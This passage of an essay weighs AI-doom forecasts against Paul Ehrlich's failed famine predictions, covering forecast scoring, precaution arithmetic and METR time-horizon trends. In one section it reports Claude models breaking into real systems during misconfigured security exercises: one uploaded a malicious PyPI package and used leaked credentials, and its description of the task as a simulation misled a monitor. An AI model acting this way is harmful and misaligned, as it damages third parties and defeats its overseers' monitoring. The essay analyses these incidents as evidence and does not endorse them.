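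*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was more exact. At the time, its writers thought 2027 the most likely year for AI with general human abilities to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, ranged from 2028 to 2032. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the scenario's passage, set in mid-2030, in which AI kills nearly everyone. He also reports that Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without a date.

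A probability like that can't fail outright, as Ehrlich's certainty did, but it should still shrink if nothing happens. Suppose someone gives doom a 25 per cent chance, spread evenly over the next twenty years. After ten safe years, half of that chance has gone, and what remains is

12.5 / (100 − 12.5) ≈ 14 per cent

If the forecaster still says 25 per cent, she needs new evidence to justify it. This test is stricter than asking for one final date, and it separates honest revision from evasion. A forecaster is right to change a date because of new evidence, but Ehrlich gave later dates without explaining why his earlier ones had been wrong.

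The same test applies to sceptics. The essay forecasts that Yudkowsky will still be predicting doom decades from now, but its author names no event that would change his own mind about AI. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to seek the truth. He may be right about debates, but Simon and Ehrlich's wager showed that a written bet with agreed measurements can at least establish who was wrong about what. No one could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the two sides would have to bet on something that should happen earlier.

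Ehrlich's stubbornness after 1980 has no direct bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A stubborn forecaster can be right, and his later stubbornness does not explain why his famine forecasts for the 1970s failed. It is a reason to give less weight to what a stubborn forecaster says about his own reliability.

### The harm done by precaution

Pessimists Archive also argues that fear does damage. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, but overstates his part in both. It argues that holding AI back would kill people whom AI-discovered drugs could have saved. It also notes that Yudkowsky wanted governments to track sales of AI chips and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

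This is an argument about what to do, and it can be sound even if the danger is real. In its simplest form, a precaution is worth taking if

p · r · L > C

where p is the chance of the disaster, r is the share of that chance that the precaution removes, L is the number of lives the disaster would cost and C is the number the precaution would cost. In his version of Pascal's wager, Ehrlich treated C as if it were zero. That was his error, and the millions of men sterilised in India show how large it was.

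Some sceptics make the opposite error and ignore the lives a pause might save. Suppose a six-month pause delayed medicines that would have saved half a million people. If an AI disaster would kill eight billion, the pause is still worth it as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 16,000, so the lost medicines alone don't settle the matter. A better objection is that r, the reduction in that chance, might be zero. Each company that stops gives its rivals a stronger reason to carry on, and six months may be too short to learn anything that makes AI safer.

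The formula has a more serious flaw. With eight billion lives on one side, it can justify almost any measure, even a war over data centres or a police state, for a small change in a probability that nobody can measure. People who believed that hundreds of millions were about to starve reasoned in much the same way about sterilisation. The overpopulation case is therefore a strong argument for ruling out some measures whatever the formula's result, and for distrusting anyone who is certain of p. It is a much weaker argument against testing AI models or delaying them, since the cruelty in India came from coercing poor people, and voluntary family planning did not lead to coercion everywhere.

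### A warning for the worried

Some people who take AI risk seriously have used the episode to question their own position. In an online discussion among effective altruists, many of whom work on AI risk, one participant suggested the campaign against overpopulation as an example of good intentions that led to terrible policies. Another thought it a poor example, because it had been reasonable to expect a crisis until plant breeders produced better wheat and rice. The person who had asked for examples then wondered whether the campaigners had reasoned well from what they knew, and whether a cause could be legitimate even when its methods were clearly wrong.

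Alexander pushed that thought furthest in the footnotes to his Astral Codex Ten dialogue on sterilisation, where a character called Coria argues that Ehrlich "did nothing wrong" in expectation. She says he had good reason to think that a population explosion would end the world, and that if he had been right, only mass sterilisation could have saved it. He sterilised no one, she adds, but put his case to governments, which is how a society decides when to override people's rights. In her view he was mistaken, and anyone who wants to do better will have to do so "by being smarter, not by being more moral". Another character replies that this could justify anything. Alexander rejects Coria's conclusion but admits that the problem bothers him, because he finds it hard to see a middle ground between her position and a libertarianism that leaves the state almost no powers.

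In the main text he does endorse one limit, which is that past atrocities should make people wary of acts that resemble them but rarely of speech, because a society that bans opinions can't correct its mistakes. On that view, Ehrlich's example is a reason to be suspicious of drastic AI policies, but not to stop anyone from warning about AI.

Coria's defence also fails on its own terms. By 1970 India's wheat harvests should have made Ehrlich less certain, and preventing births could not have saved people who were already alive. Ehrlich recommended a brutal remedy that would not have prevented the disaster he used to justify it. People who fear AI can check a harsh measure for the same mistake, without knowing how likely doom is, by asking whether the measure would work if their fear were justified.

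## How alike are the two cases?

Ehrlich's failure counts against people who fear AI only to the extent that they share the weaknesses that caused it. They share some of those weaknesses, but not his lack of expertise, which critics tend to mention first.

### Butterflies and chatbots

Ehrlich studied butterflies and relied on others for his information about Indian farming, whereas some of the people who warn about AI know the technology as well as anyone does. Christiano helped create the standard method of training chatbots on human judgements, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI. They are better placed to judge what next year's AI systems will be able to do than Ehrlich was to judge Indian farming.

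The AI forecasters' expertise is a smaller advantage than it looks, because the famine forecasters included specialists too. William Paddock was an agronomist, and Ehrlich got his gloomiest figures from two experts on India's food supply. They misjudged how quickly farmers and officials would change course, and knowing about crops did little to help them predict that. Similarly, an engineer who builds AI models may know a great deal about how capable the next model will be, but no more than anyone else about how governments, rival companies and the public will react to it. Expertise therefore gives the AI forecasters an advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do, but much less of one in predicting whether it will kill everyone.

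Demographers brought rival expertise to the population dispute because they knew how birth rates had fallen in other countries. Their nearest counterparts today are probably researchers who study how new technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but at a pace set by people. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think that people and organisations will set the speed of its effects. Their example is medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years.

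Like the demographers, Kapoor and colleagues accept part of the alarm and reject the rest. But the demographers had records from Europe and North America, where the transition to small families had already happened, while nobody has records of a society that absorbed machines more capable than its members. Kapoor and colleagues have to reason from earlier technologies, and people who expect superhuman AI deny that those are a guide. This makes the alarm about AI harder to dismiss than the famine forecast was.

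### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, only about 15 per cent of those invited. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent. Another group was asked how likely this was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. The higher figure suggests that many respondents gave impressions rather than worked-out estimates.

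A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower numbers. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Several participants later criticised the tournament in comments on Astral Codex Ten. One said that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another said that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially. A third, who took part as a biology expert, had little to contribute on AI and "just went with what everyone else was predicting". This is herding, but we can't tell from one account how many others did the same.

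Both exercises are now dated because they came before models that can work for a day on their own. Current opinion varies widely, at least among people who write about it. In November 2026 Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that if AI soon takes over its own development, everyone will probably die, "but perhaps it goes well". (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.) In the same week Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation whose main worry is that institutions will adapt too slowly.

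This spread resembles the one in 1968, when a few people were close to certain of disaster and a larger number thought the problem serious. But the moderate positions differ greatly. A moderate on population believed that fast growth would keep poor countries poor for longer. A researcher who gives the median answer to the 2023 survey believes there is a one in twenty chance of losing the human future altogether. If that loss meant the death of eight billion people, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths, twice the minimum implied by Ehrlich's forecast. Showing that the extreme forecasters are overconfident therefore does much less to settle the argument about AI than it did for the one about famine.

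### Who relies on whom

The people who worry about AI are a small group, and they know one another. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote her 2020 report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was one of the largest funders of work on AI risk. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland and METR's Megan Kinniment for comments. Burch, Vogt, Osborn and Moore had similar connections.

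They also use the same evidence. On 5 November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and within a week Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project and the researcher Tom Davidson had published new views based on it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues call the report the biggest influence on their forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Three alarmed interpretations of one report provide little more evidence than one, by the formula for correlated experts.

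Outsiders can't easily check that report either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anyone who doubted Ehrlich on Indian harvests could look them up in official statistics, so the AI forecasters' evidence is harder to check than his was.

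Yet people in the network do not all believe the same things. In late 2025, after talking with people who were much more alarmed, Redwood Research gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only a 6 per cent chance of coming true. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that AI would automate its own research sooner than he had thought, but that an explosive acceleration afterwards was far from inevitable. He would have had no reason to separate those two claims if he were merely copying others.

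AI companies can profit from both alarm and reassurance. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta mockingly paraphrases Anthropic's disclosure as "We aren't cool enough unless we break into our customer systems." Gebru and Bender, in *「超知能」近づく？*, an essay in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, add that talk of "rogue models" lets companies blame the models for the companies' own poor security. Both suspicions are reasonable, but AI companies have at least as much to gain from convincing customers and regulators that the models are safe. Nobody in 1968 stood to earn comparable sums from reassuring people about population growth, while demographers and family planning groups did raise money from the alarm. A financial motive for complacency is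 therefore a much more serious possibility with AI than with population.

### The trend behind the AI forecasts

Ehrlich extrapolated population growth, which statisticians had measured well. AI forecasters often start from METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites a Google DeepMind engineer who called this measure "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter enormously. If H₀ is the horizon today and d is the time it takes to double, then after t months it will be

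H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. At this pace, the horizon would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after 6.2 doublings, which would take 22 months, until the autumn of 2028.

The pace seems well established. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Even an error that large would shift the date above by only about four months, because the horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in roughly that time.

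A larger doubt is whether the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Both measured the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would lag the benchmarks by a year and a half. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because the task length in OpenAI's data rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

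The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. METR's newest tests included tasks that call for judgement, and its staff found none of the tests that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

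### What the forecasters leave out

AI forecasters do allow for feedback, which the famine forecasters left out, but mostly for feedback that speeds things up. Davidson describes a loop in which a more capable AI does more research, which adds to the total research effort, which produces a more capable AI. In simplified form, suppose that a 1 per cent gain at each stage produces a gain of a, b or c per cent at the next. A 1 per cent gain in capability then comes back as a gain of

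a × b × c per cent

If the product is more than one, each round is bigger than the last. If a = 1.5, b = 0.5 and c = 1, the product is 0.75, so the rounds shrink and together add up to four times the first gain. The second stage is the most doubtful, because research also needs computers for experiments, and extra AI researchers may have to wait for them. Davidson rejected the strongest versions of this objection because METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before without hitting this limit. He still thinks the limit could take hold later.

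The AI Futures Project chose to assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in its November forecast, which its members published partly to argue for such a slowdown. That assumption makes the forecast conditional, like the report of President Johnson's advisers, and more defensible than Ehrlich's. If Recht is right that such scenarios are design documents, that is another reason to read them as descriptions of what will happen if nobody interferes.

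Most of its separate methods also put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. This agreement is less impressive than it seems, because several of the methods rely on figures from Anthropic or on METR's report about the company. The report estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues turned this into a speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, which is roughly 2^0.8. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only 1.2. Their own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. Either the model was badly wrong or the measurement is too high, and they concentrated on the first possibility.

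None of this is evidence about extinction. The UN's population projections for 2000 were right, but the forecast that this growth would cause mass death from famine was wrong. Similarly, a forecast of AI research can be right without settling whether the resulting systems would want to harm anyone or be able to.

### Models that broke into real systems

The best evidence on that step comes from failures that have already happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. All four happened during security exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside contractor had set up the exercises wrongly, so the models did have access.

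In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address, but then found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the program, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

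Anthropic tested that explanation by rerunning the model from various points in the record with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and withdrew its July account, which had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The revised account is worse for Anthropic than the first, so it is hard to explain as marketing.

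Gebru and Bender have a point in calling such incidents security failures. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been properly cut off from the internet. But an open connection explains only how the models got out, not why they kept going. Another Claude model in the same situation stopped when it realised its target was real, although it carried on in most reruns.

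The incidents support one premise of the case for AI doom, that a capable model can pursue a task in harmful ways its developers neither intended nor detected beforehand. Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of anything this severe. The incidents do not support the other premises. Each model worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no hidden goals, no cooperation between models and no attempt to evade oversight. The kind of takeover Christiano fears would require AI systems with aims of their own.

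The evidence for AI doom is weaker than the evidence for famine was in 1968, at the step where both arguments most need support. Hunger was already killing millions of people a year, and Ehrlich's forecast needed that number to rise about sixfold. Four break-ins can't be scaled up to the end of humanity in the same way. Still, the lack of deaths from AI so far is weak reassurance, because the claim is about systems that don't exist yet.

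### Does dangerous AI correct itself?

A food shortage partly corrects itself, because higher prices reward farmers who grow more. Families also had fewer children for their own reasons. Neither change depended on anyone accepting Ehrlich's argument.

Customers give AI companies a similar reason to fix faults that annoy them. A company whose assistant deletes files or breaks into a supplier's network will lose business. This incentive is much weaker for rare catastrophes than for common, visible faults, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. A company worth $1 trillion that considers only its own survival saves $1 billion on average, so it won't take the precaution. If the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year's output, the same precaution saves the world $100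 billion on average. Someone else has to supply the missing incentive, as governments did with factory smoke.

Companies do respond to failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared a month after the first disclosure, and the company has since tightened its monitoring and set conditions for outside testers. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. That is real progress in a few months, but 30 per cent is still a lot, and a simulation may be a poor guide to behaviour on the internet. One of the new monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was being done.

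The biggest difference is speed. India imported its dwarf wheat seed in 1966 and had a record harvest in 1968, and in those two years its population grew by 4 or 5 per cent. At the current pace, AI time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not discover it until August, and at this pace time horizons almost quadruple in seven months. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, but a remedy designed for one generation of models may arrive when companies are already using the next.

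Kapoor and colleagues regard making models behave well as one defence among many, and think the most neglected is society's resilience, its ability to withstand failures and recover. This resembles the population case, where irrigation, relief works and grain reserves mattered as much as any change in birth rates. But building resilience takes time, and they say that institutions need serious reform.

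All of this assumes that people will still be in a position to correct things. A failed harvest leaves survivors who can plant again, while a successful AI takeover would, by definition, put an end to human correction. How much this matters depends on whether smaller failures come first and whether people learn from them. Suppose the first serious failure has a probability q of being final, and each one that isn't final teaches people enough to multiply the probability for the next by s. If s is less than one, the total risk cannot exceed

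q + qs + qs² + … = q / (1 − s)

If the first failure has a 1 per cent chance of being final (q) and each later failure has half the chance of the one before (s = one half), the total risk stays below 2 per cent however many failures follow. If people learn nothing, so that s = 1, a hundred failures give a 63 per cent chance that one of them is final. If new models become dangerous faster than people learn, s is above one and the total risk rises faster. The fall from 80 to 30 per cent is a sign that s could be below one, though the monitor's acceptance of the model's claims is a sign that it might not stay there.

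Some people doubt that an AI failure could be final. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that a hostile AI would depend on supply chains that are easy to sabotage, and that dozens of countries have large rural populations that could feed themselves. This is a good argument against extinction within a few years, since killing the last million people is far harder than killing the first billion. It is weaker against permanent loss of control, which could happen even if many people survived. The history of population offers little reassurance about either outcome, because nothing in it could have been final. Still, the possibility of a final failure doesn't make one likely.

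### Forecasts with dates

Ehrlich said famine was certain and named the decade. Claims about AI range from Yudkowsky's, that doom is nearly certain, to those of superforecasters, who put the probability at fractions of a per cent. Yudkowsky gives no date, but several forecasts by people who follow AI closely do.

| Forecaster | Forecast | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Time horizon of 24 hours (median), probably between 15 and 40 | End of 2026 |
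| Anthropic, as set out by Redwood Research | "Powerful AI" will exist | Early 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep AI researchers alone than the best human ones without AI: likely | End of 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks: 35 to 65 per cent | End of 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover: "high risk" | Late 2029 |

A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ehrlich put p at 1 and the famines didn't come, so he scores 1, the worst possible result. Someone who says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens, and a single forecast between 35 and 65 per cent can't score very well or very badly. Only a long series of forecasts can separate a good forecaster from a lucky one. Christiano's "high risk"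 can't be scored because it has no number.

The prediction's wording also makes it hard to test, because nobody can observe which researchers a company would rather keep if it had to choose. The condition about a deliberate slowdown needs a definition before the end of 2027, or any company's delay could be used to excuse a failed prediction.

Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows that a prediction can be hard to judge even when it gives a number and a date. By March, METR had estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) declared her forecast much too conservative, ten months before it was due. She may have conceded too early, because METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from a new set of tasks.

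The AI Futures Project has been unusually willing to grade its own predictions. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) filled their scenario, *AI 2027*, with measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on these had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75. At 65 per cent, the leap to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The group has since moved its dates in both directions and published its reasons each time, whereas Ehrlich moved his dates without explaining why. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", and added other methods.

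Nearly all the forecasts that anyone can score are about what AI will be able to do. Even if they all came true, they would not test whether such capable AI leads to doom, just as accurate population figures did not test whether population growth would lead to famine. Forecasts about how AI behaves would come closer. Someone who expects disaster could predict now how often the models of 2027 will take the harmful action in Anthropic's simulated break-in, or whether investigators will find a model hiding its actions from the company running it. Someone who expects the problem to correct itself could predict lower figures for the same tests.
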